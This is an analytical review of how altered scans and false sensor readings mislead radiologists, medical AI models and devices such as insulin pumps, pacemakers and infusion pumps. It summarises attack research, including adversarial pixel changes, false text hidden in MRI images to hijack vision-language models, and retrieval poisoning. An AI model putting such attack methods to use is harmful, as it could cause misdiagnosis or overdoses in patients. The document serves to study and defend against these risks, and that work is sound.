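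Removing a tumour from a scan is also more dangerous than adding one if the patient is really ill, because nobody has a reason to order another test when the scan looks healthy. When tumours were added, the radiologists thought that every patient needed follow-up and that a third needed a biopsy or surgery immediately. A biopsy could reveal the mistake, though it is an invasive procedure.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested the attack on a screening model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer detection competition in 2017. They write that the attack fooled it every time, but in their detailed results it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with tumours removed. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours, so it would have supported the radiologists' mistake.

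The experiment tested the parts of the attack separately. The hospital test used a dummy, while the radiologists read altered scans from a public research collection and were asked to look only for lung nodules. A radiologist in a hospital might compare the scan with an earlier one and wonder why a large tumour had vanished without treatment.

### Recognising generated images

In 2019 an attacker had to train special networks for 26 hours each. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors that follow written instructions can now realistically add or remove signs of disease in genuine scans.

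RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) summarises the largest of the recent tests by number of readers, which involved 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them generated. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays from a set that included images made with ChatGPT. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned generated images. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they sorted an average of 75% of the images correctly, when guessing would give 50%. More experienced radiologists did no better than less experienced ones.

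The study most relevant to tampering is *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They used two general-purpose image generators to make 1,280 chest X-rays showing disease, half from a written description alone and half from the same description plus a real, normal X-ray. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, judged these and 320 real X-rays one at a time.

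The table compares their results with two other tests. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) used X-rays from earlier generators. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged real and generated MRI images of pituitary tumours. The last column averages the two before it, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Images | Fakes recognised | Real images accepted | Average |
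|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (*Eyes Tell the Truth*) | 74% | 86% | 80% |
| Chest X-rays from text alone (Wang and colleagues) | 56% | 92% | 74% |
| Chest X-rays from text and a real X-ray (Wang and colleagues) | 34% | 92% | 63% |
| Pituitary MRI | 19% | 83% | 51% |

Radiologists recognised X-rays made from text alone about as often as those in the RSNA study, at an average of 74% against 75%. Fakes made from a real X-ray were harder to recognise, probably because the generator could keep the real ribs, heart outline and image grain and had to invent only the disease. An attacker altering a patient's scan would have the same advantage. Across all the fakes, the radiologists recognised 55% of false collapsed lungs, which require a fine line at the lung's edge, but only 39% of false pneumonias.

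In another test, four readers could not tell generated bone scans from real ones. Their average accuracy was 48% to 49%, according to *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*.

A second opinion does not necessarily help radiologists detect a fake. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, radiologists reached 96.7% accuracy by voting together, but voting favours the majority view even when it is wrong. If each of three radiologists independently recognises a fake 34% of the time, a majority recognises it only 27% of the time. If one radiologist's suspicion is enough to flag an image, the three catch 71% of fakes but also flag about 21% of real images.

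Even one radiologist's false alarms would be a problem in a hospital, where fakes are presumably rare. In Wang and colleagues' study, radiologists called 7.6% of real X-rays fake. If one X-ray in 10,000 were fake, a radiologist with the same error rates would flag about 2,200 real X-rays for every fake they caught. The error rates might differ in a hospital, because 80% of the study's images were generated, which may have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual.

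Radiologists spotted fakes much more easily when they had a real image for comparison. Wang and colleagues took the fakes based on real X-rays and showed each radiologist the ones he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists then picked out 79% of the fakes from one generator and 84% from the other. But they knew that one image in each pair was fake, and radiologists at work don't have that hint.

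None of these newer tests used CT scans with a small tumour added or removed, so they do not replace the 2019 experiment. A generator that redraws a whole X-ray may leave traces far from the disease, where a local edit would leave none.

### Who would alter a scan

Money is one motive for altering medical images. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for removing a mole only if software classifies the mole as cancerous from a photograph. A dishonest clinic could submit a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer checked whose mole it was, the clinic might instead make changes to the right patient's photograph that are too small for a person to see. A drug company could also alter images taken after treatment to make a trial look successful.

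Other attackers might want to hurt someone or cause disruption. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker could give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis, sabotage a rival's research, or alter a few scans and demand a ransom to reveal which ones. The ransom attack could work even if few scans were altered, because doctors would have to doubt every scan.

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects that Finlayson and colleagues mostly treat doctors as the likely attackers and neglect insurers' incentives. Doctors already adjust what they enter into automated systems to correct the systems' mistakes, and Slee argues that strict checks for tampering would also block these corrections. The criticism of Finlayson and colleagues' 2019 article is fair, but their 2018 paper did include an insurer that alters eye images to avoid paying for surgery.

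Most fraud does not require altering a scan. Finlayson and colleagues point out that billing for a more expensive service than the one provided is already widespread in the United States. Their 2018 paper mentions a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations.

Fraud involving medical images can be simple. Staff at a hospital in Wuxi, China, wrote false hospital records and copied matching images from a database of real patients, China Daily reports. A radiologist at the hospital exposed the scheme, and the authorities took criminal measures against 15 people, according to Global Times. Investigators found nearly identical CT images filed under several patients' names, according to The Nanjinger's *Wuxi Hospital Shut Down and 15 Investigated as Criminals in Insurance Fraud*. Software that detects duplicates could catch this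 kind of fraud, but if insurers start using it, fraudsters will have more reason to alter images instead of copying them.

The Wuxi case involved genuine scans attached to false records, not altered ones. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated attacks on medical AI had "yet to be found" in health care. In 2026 RSNA still described hackers inserting false images into a hospital's records as something that could happen. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a hospital that missed an altered scan would probably record an ordinary misdiagnosis.

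### Blurred images and mixed-up patients

Scans also go wrong without an attacker. A patient who moves during a scan can blur the image or leave streaks across it. This can hide a tumour, but the radiologist can usually see that the image is poor and ask for another. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents software tools for checking X-ray quality, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

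A mix-up between patients is harder to notice, because the image is sharp and genuine but has the wrong name on it. Technicians therefore check a patient's identity against the details on the scanner's computer. A digital signature would not catch the mix-up, since nobody changed the file after the scan. Comparing the image with the patient's earlier ones might catch it. Finlayson and colleagues note that X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The same comparison could expose a clinic that submits another patient's scan, but it would not reveal a small added tumour if the rest of the anatomy still matched.

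## What do medical AI models and the clinicians using them do with a corrupted image?

A corrupted image can make a medical AI model miss a disease or report one that isn't there. Models that also read a patient's notes often follow the notes and largely ignore the image, so their output changes little whether the scan is false or true. Many clinicians follow the AI when it is wrong, especially those with little experience.

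### How a small change reverses a diagnosis

A simple image classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total, s, into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose an X-ray has 224 × 224 pixels, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and s is 1, which gives a 73% probability of pneumonia. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.03, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers s by only 0.00003, but all 50,176 changes together lower it by 1.5, and the probability drops to 38%. Random noise of the same strength would typically move s by less than 0.01, because most of its effects cancel out.

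Real diagnostic networks are more complicated, but attackers can calculate a similar change from the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where x is the image, L is the model's error and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time.

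Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, used both methods on a network that classifies chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. They measured its performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With ε at 0.03, where the changes to the image were practically invisible, FGSM reduced the score to 49 and ten steps of PGD reduced it to 0.

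Classifiers that resist such pixel changes may still be vulnerable to other false images. *CoRPA* (2025) describes an attack that starts from clinical findings, such as a feature a radiologist might miss or misidentify, and generates a matching false report and X-ray. Classifiers that withstood the usual attacks were less robust to this one.

The false tumours in *CT-GAN* fooled both radiologists and a screening model. A calculated pixel change usually fools only the model, so a radiologist who reads the scan independently can still reach the right diagnosis.

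### From a wrong finding to a wrong report

A report-writing model turns a scan into numerical features, then writes the report one word at a time, choosing each word based on the features and the preceding words. A small shift in the features may change "a nodule" to "no nodule". The rest of the report then tends to fit that choice, for example by recommending no follow-up, so the report can be wrong but internally consistent.

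In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) attacked two models that write chest CT reports, causing them to omit nodules and lesions or invent them. The attack altered both the scan and the text prompt given to the model. An attacker would need access to both, and the result does not show how much damage the altered scan would do alone.

An attacker may not need to alter the diseased area of an image. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used software to outline the part of each image that matters for the diagnosis, then changed only patches of the background, by up to about 6% of the brightness range. They designed the changes partly to draw the target model's attention away from the disease, and calculated them using four freely available image models. They tested the attack on six other models with 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans,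 and skin photographs.

An AI judge scored how successfully each attack produced a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The average score was 0.79 for InternVL, an open general-purpose model, and 0.68 for a medical model based on Llama. It was lower for models that reason before answering, at about 0.46 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for MedVLM-R1. Without the part of the attack that diverts attention, Gemini's score fell to 0.27, which suggests that this part accounted for much of the attack's success.

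On OpenAI's GPT-5, the paper's attack scored 0.408 on a measure that also rewards keeping the image similar to the original. The paper reports this as nearly double the best earlier result, 0.225, but its detailed results give one earlier attack 0.33, so the improvement was much smaller. The paper also describes the attack as stealthy enough to deceive human experts. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, gave the altered images better quality ratings than those from earlier attacks, but this did not test whether radiologists would notice the changes during ordinary work.

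### Words hidden in a scan

Many vision-language models can read text in an image, so an attacker can write false text into the image, which is simpler than calculating a pattern. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether brain MRI scans showed a tumour. They used 600 studies, first unaltered and then with a false radiology report written into the image.

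With unaltered scans, the median model was right 69% of the time and wrongly reported a tumour in 41% of healthy patients. With the report visible in the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy patient. Because a radiologist would notice a paragraph of text across a brain scan, the researchers also tested text that people could not see. With the hidden text, the median false-positive rate was 84% and accuracy fell to 43%, which is worse than guessing would achieve if half the patients had tumours.

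The researchers also tried a prompt designed to protect the models from such text. It reduced the median false-positive rate for hidden text to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy patient. None of the ten models had been validated for clinical diagnosis, and their error rate on clean scans was far too high for that use. The weakness resembles the one that lets a written sign redirect a driving model.

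### When the notes outweigh the image

Written notes can override an image even when nobody has tampered with either. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays, each paired with text from the patient's records. Half the X-rays were normal, and half showed one of five conditions. The researchers removed the text or the X-ray, or replaced one of them with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table shows how often four of the models gave the original patient's diagnosis.

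| Model | X-ray alone | Text alone | Both | Opposite X-ray, original text | Original X-ray, opposite text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 83% | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 83% | 83% | 82% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50% | 80% | 81% | 80% | 20% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 20% |

Restrepo and colleagues report that, across the eight models, an opposite X-ray overturned 2% to 15.5% of previously correct answers, while opposite text overturned 31% to 66%. At first sight, the models therefore seem robust to a false image.

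The text figures look too low. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so at least 66 of every 83 correct answers, or about 80%, must have changed. The reported percentages seem to be shares of all cases. If so, recalculating them as shares of correct answers would also raise the upper figure for a swapped X-ray, but to no more than about 23%.

The last two columns of the table show almost the same behaviour. The X-ray and the text disagree, and the model follows the text. A model that used only the text, and read it with 83% accuracy, would score 83% with an opposite X-ray and 17% with opposite text. GPT-5 and Gemini were within one percentage point of both figures.

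A model like this is hard to mislead with an altered X-ray because the X-ray barely affects its answer. For the same reason, it can't use a genuine X-ray to correct a mistake in the notes. If a doctor writes "no effusion" and the X-ray shows fluid around the lung, the model will probably repeat the mistake. It would also be a poor check on tampering with the notes.

Favouring the text can still be sensible for a model that reads images badly. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from X-rays alone and 83% from text alone. If those errors were independent, the text-based answer would be right in about 71% of cases where the two answers differed. The paper describes the text as a radiology report in some places and as clinical history in others. If it contained a radiologist's findings, the models had little need to interpret the X-ray. Telling the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful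 difference.

Adding more text can also lower accuracy. When the researchers added up to five older reports, mostly about other parts of the body, such as a knee or a wrist, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, but the accuracy of MedGemma 1.5, a smaller medical model, fell from 85% to 71%. Not all of the added text was irrelevant, because one of the five reports was a contradictory one from an earlier chest X-ray.

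*Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions* also found that seeing the picture did not significantly improve either chatbot's answers to medical exam questions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that text-only models were as accurate as many models that received both the text and the X-ray, but that only models that actually used the X-ray performed as well as radiologists. Some models can therefore read a scan, but high accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence that a particular model can.

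### Missing slices and poor photographs

When the important part of a scan is missing, a model should answer "unsure". In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested this with MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had cancer that had spread there. The researchers removed every slice in which experts had marked the tumour or the swelling around it. The four models had the option to answer "unsure", but in the worst case they still named one of the two cancers 76.1% of the time.

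Even with all the slices present, reversing their order changed up to 48.9% of MedGemma's answers, but only 5.6% to 14.4% of GPT-5.4's. Listing the two possible diagnoses in the opposite order changed up to 67.8% of MedGemma's answers. A hospital could therefore get a different diagnosis because of how its software sorts the files, even if the scanner works correctly.

Ordinary loss of image quality may make a model depend more on text. *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* tested bone tumour diagnosis using smartphone photographs, with glare and distortion, of scans on a screen. The models sometimes followed the written history despite obvious signs of cancer, including a 13-centimetre mass. The study did not repeat the test with clean images, and the poor photographs may have contributed little, since Restrepo and colleagues saw the same preference for text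 with good images.

### Does a second kind of input protect?

Mozhegova and colleagues also compared three ways of combining their X-ray network with a language model that read the accompanying report. Early fusion joined the image and text features before classification. Late fusion used a separate classifier for each input and learned how much weight to give each result. The simplest method added the two classifiers' scores. The table shows the F1 score for each method.

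| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| Image, small change (PGD, ε = 0.03) | 91 | 92 | 15 |
| Image, large change (PGD, ε = 0.2) | 19 | 84 | 4 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 50 | 33 | 57 |
| Half the words deleted | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| Small image change and synonyms | 13 | 31 | 1 |

The same small change that reduced the image network's score to 0 barely affected late fusion. The simple sum did badly because an attacker can push the image score far enough in one direction to outweigh a correct text score. A learned weight can limit this, much as giving LiDAR more weight than the camera protects a car from camera errors.

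Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining inputs makes a model more robust. Their results support this for attacks on the image, but late fusion did slightly worse than the text model alone when they replaced words with synonyms (33 against 37). The text included the radiologist's findings and overall impression, so it often contained the answer. Late fusion probably resisted the altered X-rays largely by relying on the report.

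The synonym attack was also crude. One altered report contained "Pleural infinite are unmortgaged", presumably meant to say that the pleural spaces were clear. A doctor would notice this at once, but an automated system might not pass the report to a doctor first.

The text offers this protection only if its author did not rely on the corrupted image. In a retrieval system, the image determines which text the model reads. The system converts an X-ray into a list of numbers, searches a library for the reports whose numbers match most closely, and passes those reports and the X-ray to a language model. Anyone who alters the X-ray can therefore also change which reports the model receives as supporting evidence.

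Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Medusa* with 100 normal chest X-rays and a library of 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal ones. They altered only the X-rays, because the operator of such a system usually controls its main prompt. The changes moved each X-ray's numerical representation closer to those of the pneumonia reports, so the search returned the wrong reports and the model often wrote that the patient had pneumonia. They calculated the changes on other models, without access to the target system's internals.

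With changes of up to 3% of the brightness range, the Medusa attack succeeded in 57% to 98% of cases, depending on the search model and the language model. The highest rates, 90% and 98%, were against the search model PMC-CLIP. Two earlier attacks did almost as well against it, even with much smaller changes, so these rates are due more to PMC-CLIP's weakness than to Medusa's strength. Against another search model, MONET, Medusa succeeded 62% to 63% of the time, while the earlier attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time with the same 3% limit. Medusa still succeeded 39% to 57% of the time against four defences that clean or resize the image before the search.

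An AI model judged whether each attack had worked, and it agreed with human annotators on 96.6% of a separate sample of reports. The tests used two 7-billion-parameter language models, small by current standards, and a library in which half the reports described the attacker's chosen disease. A larger library with many diseases might make it harder for an attacker to steer the search. The attack only made healthy patients appear diseased, so the results do not show how easily it could hide pneumonia.

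### What clinicians do with a wrong answer

A clinician can reject a model's wrong answer, but automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, makes this less likely. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

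According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

In that test, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, yet the radiologists still followed many of the wrong ratings. Hospital staff might be even less suspicious if an attacker altered one scan after the AI had worked well for months.

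An all-clear from an AI model can also change where a radiologist looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median reader detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning, and readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. An attack that hides disease from the model could therefore make a radiologist less likely to find it, even though it is still visible in the scan.

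*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how real mistakes by commercial AI software affected radiologists. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries, in 20 brain scans, half of which the software had falsely marked. They read each scan once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. The three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The three most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

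The software also raised the inexperienced radiologists' detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. The share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The study's instructions may have increased the AI's influence, because the radiologists had to look at its marks before the original images. They had also seen five examples in which it was right.

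Two radiologists told the researchers that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a finding marked by AI even if they doubted it. Better training in reading scans would not remove that pressure.

### How large the effect is without a trusted AI

The mammography comparison is between wrong advice and correct advice, so some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled. Separating the two effects requires measuring how well the same people do with no advice.

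*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares participants' radiography diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. At those rates, AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 74% of the time. This average improvement offers little protection to a patient whose scan an attacker has targeted.

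The harm may be smaller here because participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians also made a diagnosis first. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the clinician's first answer in only 13 of those 46 cases, so wrong AI advice can explain few of the new errors. But these studies also differ from the mammography experiment in their images, readers and AI systems, so they do not prove that making a diagnosis first limits the harm.

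Ear specialists at professor level accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time when it disagreed with their first answer, compared with 80% for junior residents. Greater caution did not always help, because the AI was usually right. When clinicians of any level rejected its advice, their final diagnosis was correct only 32% of the time.

Clinicians therefore need to know when to distrust an AI, which is difficult. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations from the AI often helped them trust accurate systems more and inaccurate ones less, but sometimes made them accept wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed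 wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

### From a wrong diagnosis to a wrong treatment

Few of these experiments measure decisions about the patient's care, and those that do mostly measure only which test clinicians would recommend next. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced radiologists recommended a follow-up MRI in 21 of 30 readings of false marks with the AI, compared with 9 without it. They recommended an invasive examination of the arteries only once with the AI and once without it. The extra MRI scans would take time and cause worry, but they might reveal the mistake before anyone operated.

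Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to choose between routine screening, a follow-up scan, more imaging and a biopsy for 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was correct for some residents and wrong for others. Residents early in their training chose the right action 77.3% of the time with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, their rate fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% with a correct estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

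Wrong estimates affected these advanced residents much less than wrong ratings affected the most experienced mammography readers. One possible reason is that the residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of interpreting images. A low risk estimate is easier to question when a description clearly suggests cancer than when the reader sees a faint shadow on a mammogram. The study also had no group without an AI estimate, so the fall among early-stage residents again combines the loss of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

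In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided whether to give or withhold a treatment. They struggled to learn from patient outcomes that contradicted the AI's suggestions. The task was much simpler than a real decision, with only two options and little information about each patient. The researchers did not tell participants whether the AI had been validated, so they may have assumed that it had.

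None of these experiments used wrong advice from a model that an attacker had deceived with an altered scan. The false marks in the aneurysm study were on real features that can resemble an aneurysm, such as a looping artery. But an attacker who fools only the model might make it mark ordinary tissue, which a radiologist could reject more easily.

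## What happens when a medical device acts on a false reading?

A falsely high glucose reading can make an insulin pump give an overdose before anyone can intervene. False signals can also cause errors in heart implants and intravenous drug pumps. Researchers have deliberately caused such errors in laboratories, but the injuries listed in recent recalls resulted from faults. The glucose sensors in one recall are associated with 860 serious injuries and seven deaths.

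### How a false high becomes an overdose

*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) explains that an automated insulin system bases its doses on the sensor's latest readings, though patients often still enter meal doses themselves. According to *GlucoAgent* (2026), commercial pumps also adjust insulin based on glucose forecasts, so a false reading can change the dose by changing the forecast.

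Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), exactly on target, but the sensor reads 180. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, a figure known as the correction factor. A simple system calculates

dose = (reading − target) / correction factor = (180 − 120) / 40 = 1.5 units.

This dose should lower glucose by 60 mg/dL. It would be right for someone at 180, but it takes this patient down to about 60. The usual threshold for low glucose is 70, according to *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026). Severe lows can cause seizures, coma and death.

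If the sensor reads too high by an amount e and the system doses insulin to bring the reading down to its target, the patient's true glucose ends at target − e, whatever the correction factor. With a target of 120 mg/dL, any error above 50 mg/dL brings true glucose below 70 mg/dL. In practice, food, exercise and insulin already in the body also affect the result, and many systems spread the dose over time.

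Further readings help only if the error goes away. A sensor that still reads 60 mg/dL too high will show 120 when the true glucose has fallen to 60, and nothing in the data will indicate a problem. A low-glucose alarm set at 70 would not sound until the true level reached 10. If the sensor recovers in time, the pump can stop giving insulin, but as *GlucOS* (2024) points out, it cannot remove what it has already delivered.

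### When the reading is too low

Suppose the true glucose is 180 mg/dL and the sensor reads 60. An automated pump would stop giving insulin, and a patient who trusted the reading would eat something sugary. If the snack raises glucose by 50, the true level is 230 and the sensor shows 110. The treatment seems to have worked, so the patient has little reason to check.

High glucose usually does harm more slowly than low glucose. But someone with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for long enough can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

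Security researchers have tended to worry more about overdoses than about missed doses. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) scored the danger of false glucose forecasts. They gave a weight of 64 to forecasting a low level as high, but only 8 to forecasting a high level as low and 2 to forecasting a normal level as low. They set these weights without help from medical specialists. The order is reasonable for a single dose, but it doesn't account for how long the error lasts. A sensor that reads too low for days can cause many missed doses.

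### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors might read too low. It had found the problem through internal testing and traced it to one of several production lines, where it said it had fixed the cause. The announcement covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had already expired or been used. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all in other countries.

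The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued an early alert on 2 December. On 4 February 2026 it classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries as of 7 January, with deaths still at seven. Some of the extra 124 injuries may have happened before those six weeks, because publicity about a recall can prompt people to report earlier injuries.

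This was a manufacturing fault, and neither notice mentions tampering. The notices do not establish that false readings caused the seven deaths, which Abbott describes as "potentially associated" with the problem. People with diabetes can die of other causes while wearing a faulty sensor, and the notices give no details of individual cases. Most of the reported injuries happened outside the United States, but the notices do not give the number of affected sensors Abbott sold there, so we cannot calculate a worldwide injury rate.

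Both notices warn mainly about decisions that patients make themselves, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. Having a person choose the dose is a weak safeguard if that person relies on the same false reading that a pump would use. Similarly, a second radiologist adds little protection when both read the same altered scan.

Abbott had also recalled some Libre 3 sensors in 2024 for the opposite fault, falsely high readings like the one in the worked example. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reported two injuries and no deaths. Because the 2024 fault affected only a small number of sensors, these figures do not show that false highs are safer than false lows.

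### False heartbeats in pacemakers and defibrillators

A pacemaker measures the heart's electrical activity through wires called leads and sends a small pulse if it detects no beat. An implanted defibrillator can also deliver a much stronger shock of around 25 joules if it detects a dangerous rhythm. A false signal that looks like a normal heartbeat can stop a pulse that the patient needs, while one that looks like a dangerous rhythm can trigger a needless shock.

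In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) produced both errors with electromagnetic interference. The leads pick up the interference like an antenna, and the device cannot simply filter it out because it occupies the same frequencies as the heart's own signal. The team tested one pacemaker and three defibrillators. The table gives the median maximum distance for each device.

| Test condition | Pacing stopped | False shock |
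|---|---|---|
| Open air | 0.68 to 1.57 m, all four devices | 1.67 m, one of three defibrillators |
| Only the lead tips in salt water | 3 and 5 cm, two devices tested | None |
| Device and leads in salt water | None | None |
| Synthetic human body | 8 cm, one device tested | Not reported |

In open air, the transmitter stopped the defibrillator from pacing at a distance of 1.57 metres. When a cardiologist implanted the defibrillator in the synthetic body, with salt water circulating through a model heart, that distance fell to 8 centimetres. An attacker with this equipment would almost have to touch the patient's chest. The 8-centimetre result comes from two trials, and a stronger transmitter might reach farther.

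The paper's summary is slightly misleading on this point. It gives a range of under 5 centimetres with both the leads and the devices immersed, but the detailed results show no effect on pacing in that setup. The devices with known dates were from 2005 to 2007, so the results are weak evidence about current implants.

Foo Kune and colleagues also caused a false reading on an external heart monitor of the kind used in hospitals. They connected it to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood, and the monitor reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. To make this work, they left two of the monitor's leads disconnected and put them within 5 centimetres of the antenna.

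### Light that changes a drip

Some hospital infusion pumps check their flow by counting drops. An infrared beam crosses the chamber where the drug drips, and each drop briefly weakens the beam. In *This ain't your dose*, Park, Son and colleagues (2016) attacked two commercial pumps of this type by shining an infrared laser at the sensor.

A bright, steady light overwhelms the sensor, so it stops registering real drops. One pump pumped faster in response. Briefly switching the light off makes the sensor register a false drop, because the sudden dimming looks like a drop falling. Both pumps then slowed down, because the false drops made it appear that enough fluid was already flowing. The team avoided the first pump's alarm by following each period of missing drops with enough false ones to make the total look right.

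At the slowest speed tested, the first pump delivered up to 3.33 times the intended amount in ten minutes. At twice that speed it delivered about twice the intended amount, and at three times that speed the attack had no effect. The second pump kept its normal speed even when the light blinded its sensor, so a false reading did not always lead to an overdose. False drops reduced the amount delivered by either 35% or 45%, as the paper gives both figures.

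Park and colleagues did most of their tests from about 10 centimetres, but they also fooled a sensor from 12 metres, a much more practical distance for an attacker than 8 centimetres. The attacker still needs a clear line of sight and has to hit a small target. The tests measured fluid in a cylinder, and the effect on a patient would depend on the drug. Tripling the flow of a salt solution for ten minutes might do no harm, while tripling the flow of a strong sedative could stop a patient's breathing.

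### False readings in a glucose forecast

Many glucose monitors send their readings to a phone by Bluetooth. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an attacker alters those readings in transit. In their example, a neural network uses the readings to forecast glucose for the next 30 or 60 minutes, and an app recommends a dose based on the forecast. The algorithm in the commercial app they had in mind is not public, so they tested a published research model on recorded patient data.

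In the 2025 follow-up, the attack could make the model forecast high glucose for someone whose level was normal. Its success rate among six patients ranged from 67.4% to 100% when they had not eaten recently, and from 44.2% to 97.9% after meals. Patients whose glucose was usually normal tended to be harder to attack.

We can tell little from these rates about whether the neural network is especially easy to fool. The attacker replaced glucose readings with values that count as high, above 125 mg/dL before meals or above 180 after them. A simple dose calculator would also recommend too much insulin if it received a reading of 250 for someone whose glucose was actually 110. To show that the network added to the danger, Elnawawy and colleagues would need to compare it with such a calculator on the same false readings.

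Recorded data also cannot show what happens after the dose. In the system described, the patient must approve each dose. Some patients would notice a recommendation that was far too high, but an extra 1.5 units could look ordinary.

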